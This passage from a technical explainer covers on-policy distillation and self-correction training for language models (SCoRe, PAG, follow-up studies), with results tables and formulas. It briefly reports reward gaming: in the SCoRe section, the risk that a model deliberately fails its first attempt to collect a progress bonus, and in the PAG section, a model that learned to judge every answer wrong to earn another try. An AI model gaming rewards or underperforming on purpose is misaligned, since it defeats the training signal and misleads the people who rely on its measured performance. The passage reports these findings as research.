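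The feedback pointed in a better direction on wrong answers than on right ones. On BoolQ, the average was 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones for the larger student, and 0.044 and 0.011 for the smaller student. The pattern was similar on MMLU's exam questions, though for the larger student the difference in simple averages could have been due to chance.

No teacher was best in every case. On BoolQ, the smaller student's highest score, 0.047, came from using its own predictions with a correct solution in the prompt, while the larger teachers scored 0.016 to 0.018. For the larger student, Qwen3-8B scored highest, at 0.053. This fits the idea that a student learns best from reasoning close to its own, but the margins of error were about 0.02 to 0.03, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

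The true agreement may be somewhat higher than these scores. Some success rates were estimated from only 20 continuations, and random error in these estimates pulls the average towards zero. The method also counts a token as good only if the current student can succeed after it, so a teacher's advice gets a low score if it is the first step of a better approach that the student hasn't yet learned to finish.

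Distilling only on problems that the student gets wrong can lower its accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Correcting or Continuing?* on competition maths, with Qwen3 and Phi-4 models and five versions of on-policy distillation. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would move in the same direction only 0.8% of the time. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when training didn't concentrate on failures.

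The two results are compatible because a student can fail one attempt at a problem it is able to solve. Armandpour and colleagues examined both right and wrong attempts at each question, so the student must have solved each one at least once. If the student never solves a question, $P_j$ is zero for every next token, and changing a single token can't help. Training still moves the student towards the teacher's way of writing, which lowers the divergence without leading to a correct answer.

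### When the estimator is at fault

Some failures occur even when the teacher's predictions are sound. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* points out that when the update uses only the token the student sampled, most rewards are negative, so a few positive tokens have a large influence. Some imbalance is unavoidable because the average reward at a prefix can't exceed zero. With only one token per prefix, however, the imbalance makes the update depend heavily on which tokens the student happens to sample, including filler words.

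Differences in how models split text into tokens add to the problem. A student may write the tag that opens its reasoning as three tokens: a bracket, the word "think" and another bracket. If the teacher normally joins the first bracket and the letters "th" in one token, it gives the student's first token a low probability, even though both models would write the same tag.

The proposed fix compares the two models over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and has the student avoid very unlikely tokens when it writes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 28.2% on five maths tests before distillation, and its teacher averaged 56.0%. Sampled-token distillation raised the student's score to 36.4%, and the fix raised it to 41.7%. But simply excluding the problematic special tokens brought sampled-token distillation to 40.7%, which is 4.3 of the 5.3 points that the fix gained over it.

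Even these differences are uncertain. Most of the 4.3 points come from AIME 2024, a test with 30 problems, where the student solved 8 instead of 3. Over 32 attempts at the same test, sampled-token distillation averaged 20.4% and the full fix 23.6%. Restricting the student's sampling alone gave 21.6%, and comparing more tokens alone gave 17.7%, so comparing more tokens helped only when the student's sampling was also restricted.

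The fix seemed to help more when training alternated between maths and ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Average maths accuracy rose from 34.8% to 41.7%, the paper's headline 19.8% relative improvement, and success in the game rose from 90.6% to 95.3%. But when the researchers added the student's sampled token to the teacher's 32, maths accuracy fell to 26.9%, below the student's starting accuracy. The same variant had scored 42.9% when they trained on maths alone. These mixed results make it hard to recommend a particular set of tokens.

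Li and colleagues found that using only the sampled token worked about as well as using larger sets of tokens when JustRL-1.5B taught R1-Distill-1.5B. The teacher had been trained directly from the student with reinforcement learning, so the two models probably agreed on format and on most next tokens. A one-token estimate may work for models this similar but fail when they differ more.

### Repairs

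Several fixes bring the student closer to the teacher before or during distillation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers written by Qwen3-4B and then switched to on-policy distillation. This student did consistently better than one that skipped the fine-tuning. But it had seen 200,000 more teacher answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from using the later feedback better.

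Their other fix is to match the prompts to those the teacher saw in training. Copying the wording of the teacher's training prompts, while keeping the same maths problems, improved accuracy on all three tests. Using problems from the teacher's training also worked better than using other problems of the same kind, but it made the student's predictions much less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other problems.

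Luo and colleagues added complete solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 to each batch and penalized the student for moving away from its starting version. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average from 28.0% to 29.7%, and the solutions raised it further to 35.7%. Most of the gain came from fixed text, which on-policy distillation is designed to avoid. The solutions kept finished answers in the training data, but they also brought in knowledge from a much larger model, so greater stability may not explain all of the gain.

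Zhang and colleagues kept the student's text and changed the divergence at difficult prefixes. Their method normally uses the sampled-token update, but switches to forward KL where the student gives less than 20% of its probability to the tokens that make up 90% of the teacher's, or where it greatly underestimates a large part of them. Forward KL can raise the probability of a token that the student almost never samples, such as the teacher's end token.

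The table gives average maths accuracy with ordinary on-policy distillation and with each repair. The rows aren't comparable because they use different tests.

| Repair | Student | Teacher | Ordinary | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special tokens excluded (*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| Fixed solutions and penalty (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | OpenThinker3-7B | 28.9% | 36.1% |
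| Fixed solutions and penalty (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenThinker3-7B | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Forward KL where needed (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Forward KL where needed (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Both of Luo and colleagues' students scored lower with ordinary on-policy distillation than with SFT alone, which gave 31.9% and 44.1%. The main comparison has no run that fixes only the end-token mismatch, so that fix might account for part of the gains from forward KL. But students that had first undergone SFT showed similar gains of 1.4 to 2.1 points, and the gains on programming tasks were about 3 points.

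### An expert for every state

DAgger assumes an expert that can choose a good action in any state the learner reaches. A skilled driver, for example, can steer a car back from the edge of the road regardless of who steered it there. When the teacher is a language model, its next-token probabilities describe what is likely to follow a given text, which depends partly on how that text is written. If the student has repeated itself three times, a fourth repetition may be the most likely continuation, even though stopping would be more useful. The teacher can therefore predict text accurately and still guide the student poorly once the student has made a mistake.

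Some of these failures would not occur in DAgger, even with the same teacher. DAgger trains the learner on the expert's choice, so the learner can pick up an action it has never tried. The sampled-token update scores only the tokens the student produced. In the end-token case, the teacher's probabilities favored stopping, but the estimator gave the student no signal to stop. DAgger also keeps the expert's demonstrations in its data. In on-policy distillation, the initial SFT on teacher answers and the fixed solutions in each batch play a similar role.

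The argument behind DAgger's linear bound adds up the damage from each step that the learner takes over, and it also indicates where feedback on a long answer matters most. When Li and colleagues had the teacher finish the student's long outputs, the teacher's advantage fell from 37 points at token 1,000 to 2 points at token 16,000, so nearly all of the performance that the teacher could have recovered was lost in that stretch. Even a perfect teacher can't recover much of it by giving feedback on later tokens. A developer can run the same test on some of the student's outputs before training and limit the length of the training text accordingly.

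## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to correct itself?

Reinforcement learning can train a model to recover from its own mistakes without a teacher's feedback. The model makes a mistake, tries to correct it, and receives a reward if the new answer is right. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two of Google's Gemini models this way, using a method they called SCoRe. It was among the first methods to make a model's second attempt clearly better than its first without outside help.

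### Two attempts at the same problem

The model first answers a problem, then receives an instruction to rewrite its solution and correct any errors it might contain. In this setting, called intrinsic self-correction, the instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge that for itself. During training, an automatic check compares both answers with the known correct answer, but the model has no such check when it is in use.

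The model's first attempt, including any mistakes, becomes part of the prefix for its second. In one example, $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7. The first attempt multiplied $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 8$ to get 192 and incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. The second attempt reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

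Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracy of the two attempts, $f$ the share of problems on which a wrong answer becomes right, and $s$ the share on which a right answer becomes wrong. Then

$$a_2 - a_1 = f - s.$$

A model can therefore improve its second attempt by correcting more wrong answers or by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Before any of this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash turned more right answers wrong than it corrected, and its accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

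### Fine-tuning on successful corrections

Kumar and colleagues first tried SFT on the model's own corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt many MATH problems twice and built training data in two ways. STaR, an earlier self-training method, keeps only the cases in which the model corrected a wrong first answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presents the right one as the correction. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when not to change an answer.

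The table gives percentages of all 500 test problems. Self-Refine uses only prompting, and the last row shows SCoRe for comparison.

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
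| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy rose by at most 1.8 points (nine problems) from the first attempt to the second. Fine-tuning mainly taught the model to change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and in the most extreme case the second attempt never changed whether an answer was correct.

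Kumar and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is distribution shift. While training with Pair-SFT, they measured how well the model corrected both a fixed set of first answers sampled from the original model and its own current first answers. Correction of the fixed set improved throughout training, even for problems outside the training data, but correction of the model's own answers got substantially worse. The training data contained the original model's mistakes, and fine-tuning had changed which mistakes the model made. Little of the decline can have come from the model solving the easier problems on its first attempt and leaving only hard ones to correct, because first-attempt accuracy on the test problems hardly moved, from 52.6% to 52.4%.

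Their experiments with code support the same conclusion. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, written by another model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model corrected its own programs on the HumanEval benchmark, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first, while the original model's scored 3.0 points higher. This evidence is weaker because the fixed programs came from the same benchmark as the training problems, whereas HumanEval is a different benchmark. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so 1.8 points is three problems.

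The other cause is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, in which the second attempt repeats the first. They measured how much text changed between attempts. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

### Why fresh samples are not enough

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift as DAgger does, by training on the current model's own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, rewarding the second. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

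Two strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. A model can learn to improve a poor first answer, or it can learn to give the best possible first answer and then repeat it. Only learning to improve helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong, but the training reward doesn't favour it.

Another likely reason is that copying was the easiest improvement for reinforcement learning to find. On its second attempt, the untrained model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of the problems and a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6%. Copying its first answer every time would therefore have raised its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6%. Once a model always copies, it no longer samples any successful corrections, so the reward cannot reinforce them.

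### Training in two stages

SCoRe makes copying less attractive in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y_2) - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_2$ is the second answer, $r$ is 1 if an answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The weight $\beta_2$ was 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty that applies to both attempts throughout training. Since the model can't improve its first answer much, copying it gives a reward no higher than the original model's first-attempt accuracy, so the model has to fix mistakes to get a higher reward.

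In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards and the strong penalty is gone. The second attempt also gets a bonus for progress:

$$R_1 = r(y_1), \qquad R_2 = r(y_2) + \alpha\,\big[\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)\,\big],$$

with $\alpha = 10$. Fixing a wrong answer earns 11 on the second attempt, keeping a right one earns 1, leaving a wrong one wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right one costs 10.

This reward seems to encourage cheating, since a model can earn 11 by deliberately failing at first and then succeeding. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by using only $R_1$ to update the first attempt and only $R_2$ to update the second. If the first attempt also received 80% of the second's reward, failing and then succeeding would earn it 8.8, while succeeding twice would earn it only 1.8. They did try passing back 80%, but with $\alpha = 1$, so that failing first no longer earned more than succeeding twice.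 The model still collapsed into copying.

The bonus may matter more for its size than for measuring progress. The reward for a right second answer is 11 higher than for a wrong one, whether the first answer was wrong (11 instead of 0) or right (1 instead of −10). Without the bonus, the difference is 1. The first attempt's update ignores the bonus, so on average the bonus has the same effect on training as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. This makes the second attempt count for much more than the first and weakens the ordinary penalty relative to the reward. Subtracting $r(y_1)$ changes only the noise in the updates. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the bonus with a plain reward of 11, so their experiments can't show whether rewarding progress itself has any effect.

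The training was also not purely on-policy. In some experiments, the model had to correct both its own first attempts and attempts sampled earlier from the original model. Kumar and colleagues report that adding these earlier samples helped substantially in the second stage when training problems were scarce.

### What SCoRe gained

Before SCoRe training, the model's second attempt on MATH was 11.2 points less accurate than its first; after training, it was 4.4 points more accurate. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe corrected wrong first answers on 29 of the 500 problems, compared with 27 for Pair-SFT.

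Kumar and colleagues give a more favourable figure for repairs, which rose from 9.5% to 14.5% of wrong first attempts, though SCoRe had fewer of those. The 14.5% is the 5.8% of problems SCoRe repaired divided by the 40.0% it first got wrong. The same calculation for the original model gives 9.7%, slightly above the published figure. The paper prints these rates beside a fall in spoiled answers from 15.8% to 1.4%, but those are shares of all problems. As a share of right first attempts, spoiled answers fell from 30% to 2.3%.

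On code, the model did learn to correct more of its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the programming benchmark MBPP and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, the share of programs it corrected on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share it spoiled fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, a gain of 20 problems. On the fixed set of another model's faulty programs, SCoRe's repair rate was 60.6%, hardly better than Pair-SFT's 59.8%. The two methods differed far more when each model corrected its own programs.

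Correcting an answer takes as much compute as sampling a new one, so Kumar and colleagues also compared the two with total compute held equal. Sampling 32 answers to each MATH problem and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16, correcting each once, and then taking the most common answer raised it by 10.5 points. Over ten attempts, SCoRe's accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off, which isn't surprising because the model was trained on only two.

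### What each part contributes

Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained the model on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
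| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Reinforcement learning on single attempts produced the best first answers, with an accuracy of 61.8%, 9.2 points above the original model's first attempt. SCoRe's second attempt scored 2.6 points higher still but required twice as much text. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to solve the problems, which doesn't require self-correction. Training on single attempts also reduced the accuracy lost on a second attempt from 11.2 points to 2.4.

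Removing either the first stage or the bonus cut the gain between attempts by about half. Each seems to prevent some copying on its own. But 2 points is only ten problems, and the table has one score per version, so the exact size of each contribution is uncertain.

Among the SCoRe experiments, the version with STaR comes closest to testing the effect of fresh sampling. It started from the same first-stage model as full SCoRe but gained half as much between attempts, and both attempts were less accurate. Kumar and colleagues conclude that on-policy samples are especially important for self-correction. However, STaR also discards failed corrections, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less probable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples. The measurements on fixed and self-generated first answers are better evidence that fresh samples correct the distribution shift.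 Collapse needs a different remedy, because ordinary reinforcement learning used fresh samples throughout and still collapsed.

### Repeating SCoRe on other models

Later experiments reproduced the collapse, but found a smaller advantage for SCoRe. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with their own version of SCoRe, since no official code was available. Under ordinary two-attempt reinforcement learning, the smallest model's answers changed less and less between attempts, as Gemini's had. SCoRe slowed this decline, but ordinary training still produced a useful second attempt, with final accuracy close to SCoRe's. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt and after correction. Results for the first two models are on 500 MATH problems, and those for the third are averaged over four maths tests.

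| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Single attempts | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two attempts, ordinary | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

When Jiang and colleagues tested SCoRe on other models, it still gained 2.0 to 3.2 points between attempts. However, it finished only 0.5 points above ordinary two-attempt training in the best case and slightly below it in the other two. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned SCoRe less carefully. Their untrained models also lost at most 2.1 points on a second attempt, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had lost 11.2. Much of SCoRe's original 15.6-point improvement was possible only because Gemini started out so badly. *When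 Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026) suggests that such losses have since become less typical. It reports that asking for a second pass, with no special training, now tends to improve on ordinary prompting, most consistently where answers are easy to verify, although some stronger models gain little.

PAG, Jiang and colleagues' own method, prevents copying by having the model write a judgement of its first answer and try again only if it judges the answer wrong. Correct judgements earn a separate reward. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer regardless of its judgement, the collapse returned. They also confirmed that passing later rewards back is dangerous, because when the judgement earned credit from the next attempt's reward, the model learned to judge every answer wrong, which gave it another attempt. Adding SCoRe's progress bonus to PAG made little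 difference to final accuracy, which was 64.7% without it and 64.4% with it, or 65.2% when they also normalised the rewards for answering and judging separately.

Other researchers found that the success of SCoRe's first stage depends on the model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that with small models, the strong penalty on the first attempt made training break down and the reward fall to zero. A small model that had first been trained with SFT did not have this problem, even at a penalty weight of 0.25. The proposed explanation is that the small models could hardly correct anything at the start, so there were few successful corrections to reinforce.

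Training the second attempt first carried over to a visual task. In *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a model writes code to reproduce a chart and then revises it. When half of the training samples covered single attempts and half covered revisions, the model repeated its first output in 63% of cases and improved its score by only 0.05% on average. Training only the revision at first, then both attempts together, preserved the model's ability to correct itself and gave the best final score of the strategies tested.

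### When someone argues back

SCoRe's instruction says that there might be an error but gives no reason to think so. Users often give reasons, and these can be wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B and tested whether the models could keep a correct answer when given a mistaken argument against it. Each model received the same first answers to 327 questions, along with arguments against them from 17 challengers.

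| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | Accepted a right challenge to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |

On MATH, SCoRe had nearly stopped Gemini from changing right answers to wrong ones. Here, Qwen did this to slightly more of its right answers after SCoRe training than before, and Gemma still did it to about two in three. SCoRe did raise average first-answer accuracy, from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. These runs were short, at 250 and 100 updates compared with 3,000 for the original on MATH, so longer training might have had a larger effect.

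In Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, the model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, then judges the argument and answers again. Training rewards both the answers and the judgement. After training, Qwen and Gemma each kept 89.4% of their right answers. They also accepted fewer valid challenges than before (58.3% for Qwen and 63.0% for Gemma), so part of the improvement came from changing their answers less often, whether or not the challenge was valid. The average of the two rates still rose by 5 points for Qwen and 17 for Gemma.

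### Reasoning models that reconsider

Models trained with RLVR often write "wait" and check their work without being asked, which suggests that rewards for final answers have taught them to correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by finding every point where a model's reasoning reached a possible final answer. It examined 3,427 outputs on maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, some trained with reinforcement learning and others by distillation.

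More than 90% of the reasoning passages after a first answer left that answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning took up between 17% and 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, roughly what SCoRe gained from a second attempt. Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Gain in the first answer | Further gain from reconsidering |
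|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1, 7 billion parameters | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1, 32 billion parameters | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation of collapse. A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model gets it right immediately or corrects it later, and the models mostly learned to get it right immediately. But the method counts only corrections made after a complete answer. If a model fixes an arithmetic slip halfway through its solution, that improves the first answer and isn't counted as a correction.

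Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also supports the older finding about SFT. They took 6,000 problems, each with one solution that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They trained models on five mixtures of these solutions, ranging from no correcting solutions to only correcting solutions. Across all five, the chance of a right answer following a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a similar conclusion from S²R, another training method, in which reinforcement learning made self-correction usable and SFT did not.

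d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of approach in the middle of a solution, which Kang and colleagues' count misses. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, and examined over a million outputs from different stages of training. Only 6.3% contained a clear change of approach, and such changes did not become more common as training went on. On maths problems, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% when it didn't. Models may change course more often on hard problems, but the difference was still about 8 points after adjusting for the problem. Even that doesn't show that changing course does harm, since a model probably does so most often when a solution is already going badly.

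The same small model did better when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added an instruction beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy on MATH rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Their counts imply that the second pass fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started above 50% would have lost accuracy. The prompt therefore did not solve the problem of models changing right answers to wrong ones, which SCoRe had mostly solved on MATH.

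Other tests suggest that models often can find mistakes but don't. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested missed errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from outside. Adding "Wait" after an error made the models correct it more often. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. All the models sometimes recovered, including those without special training for it, but only DeepSeek's R1 did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy. R1's large-scale reinforcement learning may have made it better at recovering from a bad prefix, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to be sure. Inserted errors are also off-policy, so recovering from them may not show that a model can correct its own mistakes. Pair-SFT, for example,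 had improved at correcting a fixed set of mistakes while getting worse at correcting its own.

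## What remains of the gain when only the source of the text changes?

Kumar and colleagues' experiments with Gemini suggest that the source of the training text can matter, but most comparisons of on-policy and off-policy training also change the loss, the feedback or the amount of training. In September 2026, Piskorz and colleagues published distillation experiments that varied the source of the text separately from the other settings. Training on the student's own text gave no consistent advantage on the tasks in the training data.

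### One change at a time

In the main experiments, Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters taught students with 1 billion. Piskorz and colleagues repeated most of the work with Qwen2.5 teachers of 7 billion parameters and students of 1.5 billion. The three tasks were medical multiple-choice questions, science multiple-choice questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three given numbers to reach a target. Because a student may learn little from a teacher in the same model family, the researchers first trained a separate teacher for each task. The Llama teachers then scored 85.5% in medicine, 67.5% in science and 99.0% on Countdown, and their answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens.

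Piskorz and colleagues trained each student on outputs generated by either the student itself or the teacher. The loss was forward or reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, and the learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005. They ran all eight combinations with three random seeds each, training for 150 steps with 32 outputs per step.

Averaged over the three tasks, the best combination with student-written text scored 72%, and the best with teacher-written text scored 73%. Forward KL gave 71–73% with either source and either learning rate, while reverse KL gave anything from 35% to 72%. The Qwen models also showed no consistent advantage for either source, and forward KL generally did better than reverse KL. The results on the medical questions show how much reverse KL can depend on the text:

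| Loss | Who wrote the text | Accuracy, low learning rate | Accuracy, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | student | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Forward KL | teacher | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL | student | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Reverse KL | teacher | 5.7% | 46.0% |

At the low learning rate, on-policy training would have seemed essential to a developer who tried only reverse KL, but would have seemed to make no difference if they had tried only forward KL. The 5.7% is worse than guessing, so most of those answers were probably unusable rather than just wrong.

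The student and teacher text also differed in sampling temperature. The students generated text at temperature 1 and the teachers at 0.5, because the teachers sometimes produced degenerate text at 1, so the teacher text was less varied. When Piskorz and colleagues swapped the two temperatures on the medical questions, the score for reverse KL on teacher text rose from 5.7% to 27.0% at the low learning rate and from 46.0% to 60.3% at the high one. Some of reverse KL's failure on teacher text therefore came from the teacher's narrow sampling. Forward KL at the low learning rate changed by no more than 0.3 points.

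The overall pattern held in two further checks. One replaced the full-vocabulary loss with a single sampled token per prefix, as many on-policy implementations do. The other removed gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Without the cap, reverse KL got much worse and forward KL still worked, but neither source of text was consistently better.

### Between the teacher's text and the student's

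Piskorz and colleagues also let the text change gradually from one source to the other. At each token, they combined the student's probabilities $\pi$ and the teacher's $q$ into a sampling policy

$$p_\gamma(a) \propto \pi(a)^{(1+\gamma)/2}\; q(a)^{(1-\gamma)/2}.$$

The teacher generates the text at $\gamma = -1$, the student generates it at $\gamma = 1$, and the policy is halfway between them at $\gamma = 0$. Unlike GKD, this method mixes the two models at every token. Values above 1 or below $-1$ exaggerate the difference between the models, and a safeguard keeps the policy from favouring tokens that have low probability under both.

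In the earlier example of "5 + 2 = 7, and", the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 20%. The sampling policy writes "wait" 95% of the time at $\gamma = -2$, 90% at $-1$, 60% at 0, 20% at 1 and 8% at 2.

On Countdown, forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy across this range, and at the low learning rate it varied by only 5.2 points. Reverse KL at the low rate did well when the text was closer to the student's and got worse when it was closer to the teacher's. At the high rate, it was unstable across the whole range and occasionally collapsed. A single-seed repeat with Qwen showed a similar pattern, although reverse KL had largely recovered by the halfway point.

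The main reason is probably that reverse KL only weakly raises the probability of tokens the student rarely uses. Teacher-written text contains many such tokens, whereas on its own text the student mostly has to lower the probability of tokens it overuses. At the start of on-policy training, the students gave their own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teachers gave the same tokens about 20%.

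The evidence that forward KL tolerates such different texts is mainly experimental. The proof that similar texts produce similar forward KL updates bounds the difference between two updates by the total variation distance between the two sources' distributions over whole outputs. Two models seldom write exactly the same 100 tokens, so this distance is probably close to its maximum of 1, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. The proof also covers only one update, not a whole training run.

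Training runs that end with equal scores can also progress very differently. With forward KL on the student's own text, the Llama student's outputs became largely incoherent within the first 10 to 20 steps. Late in these outputs, the student's and the teacher's predictions were both close to uniform over the vocabulary, so the loss there was low and taught the student little. The useful feedback came from the beginning of each output, and as the student improved there, the coherent part grew longer. After 50 steps, the student already scored 37% in science and 56% in medicine when it answered at temperature 0.5, even though its training text, sampled at temperature 1, was still poor.

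A mixture of the two models could also serve as the normal source of training text. Sampling directly from the mixture is slow because both models must run at every token. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a separate model to imitate the mixture, generates the text with it, and reweights the updates to account for the difference between that text and the student's own.

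### Where the student's own text helped

The clearest benefit appeared on problems harder than those in training. Piskorz and colleagues took students trained on three-number puzzles and tested them on four-number puzzles without further training. At the low learning rate, students trained on text closer to their own scored 10–15% higher than those trained on teacher-written text. This held for both divergences, and whether the student had one attempt or ten. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that harder puzzles lead students into more dead ends, and these students had already seen dead ends in their training text, while a teacher that solves 99% of the puzzles rarely writes one.

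On the original puzzles, the choice of divergence mattered more than the source of the text. Piskorz and colleagues compared accuracy on one attempt with pass@10, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. Among students trained on their own text, forward and reverse KL gave similar accuracy on one attempt, but forward KL gave a much higher pass@10. This fits the expectation that reverse KL narrows the range of solutions a student tries.

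The advantage on harder problems did not reliably persist through reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues trained all 24 Llama students from the Countdown runs for 300 steps each on four-number puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. Students from the low-rate reverse KL runs improved quickly, whichever model had written their text, but their rewards later collapsed. The students that finished with the highest rewards had learned from teacher-written text, with either forward KL at the low learning rate or reverse KL at the high one, and had started this stage with almost no correct answers. The rewards were measured on the training puzzles rather than new ones, and the reinforcement learning used only one random seed. These results are a reason not to choose a checkpoint for RLVR by its accuracy beforehand, but they do not establish that teacher-written text prepares students better.

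Training on student-written text also reduced how much the student copied an irrelevant habit from its teacher, but only with reverse KL. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher received a worked solution to each science question and an instruction to reason in Spanish, neither of which the student saw. The student switched almost entirely to Spanish in three of the four combinations of text source and divergence, but it kept answering in English when trained with reverse KL on its own text.

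The teacher can still continue an English sentence in English, so a student that writes in English gets little pressure to change. With forward KL, the student also has to match the teacher's probability of switching languages. Each combination had only one run per learning rate, but the difference was nearly all or nothing. This resistance would be a drawback if the habit were useful, like the teacher's end token that Zhang and colleagues' student failed to learn.

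### Forgetting and the size of updates

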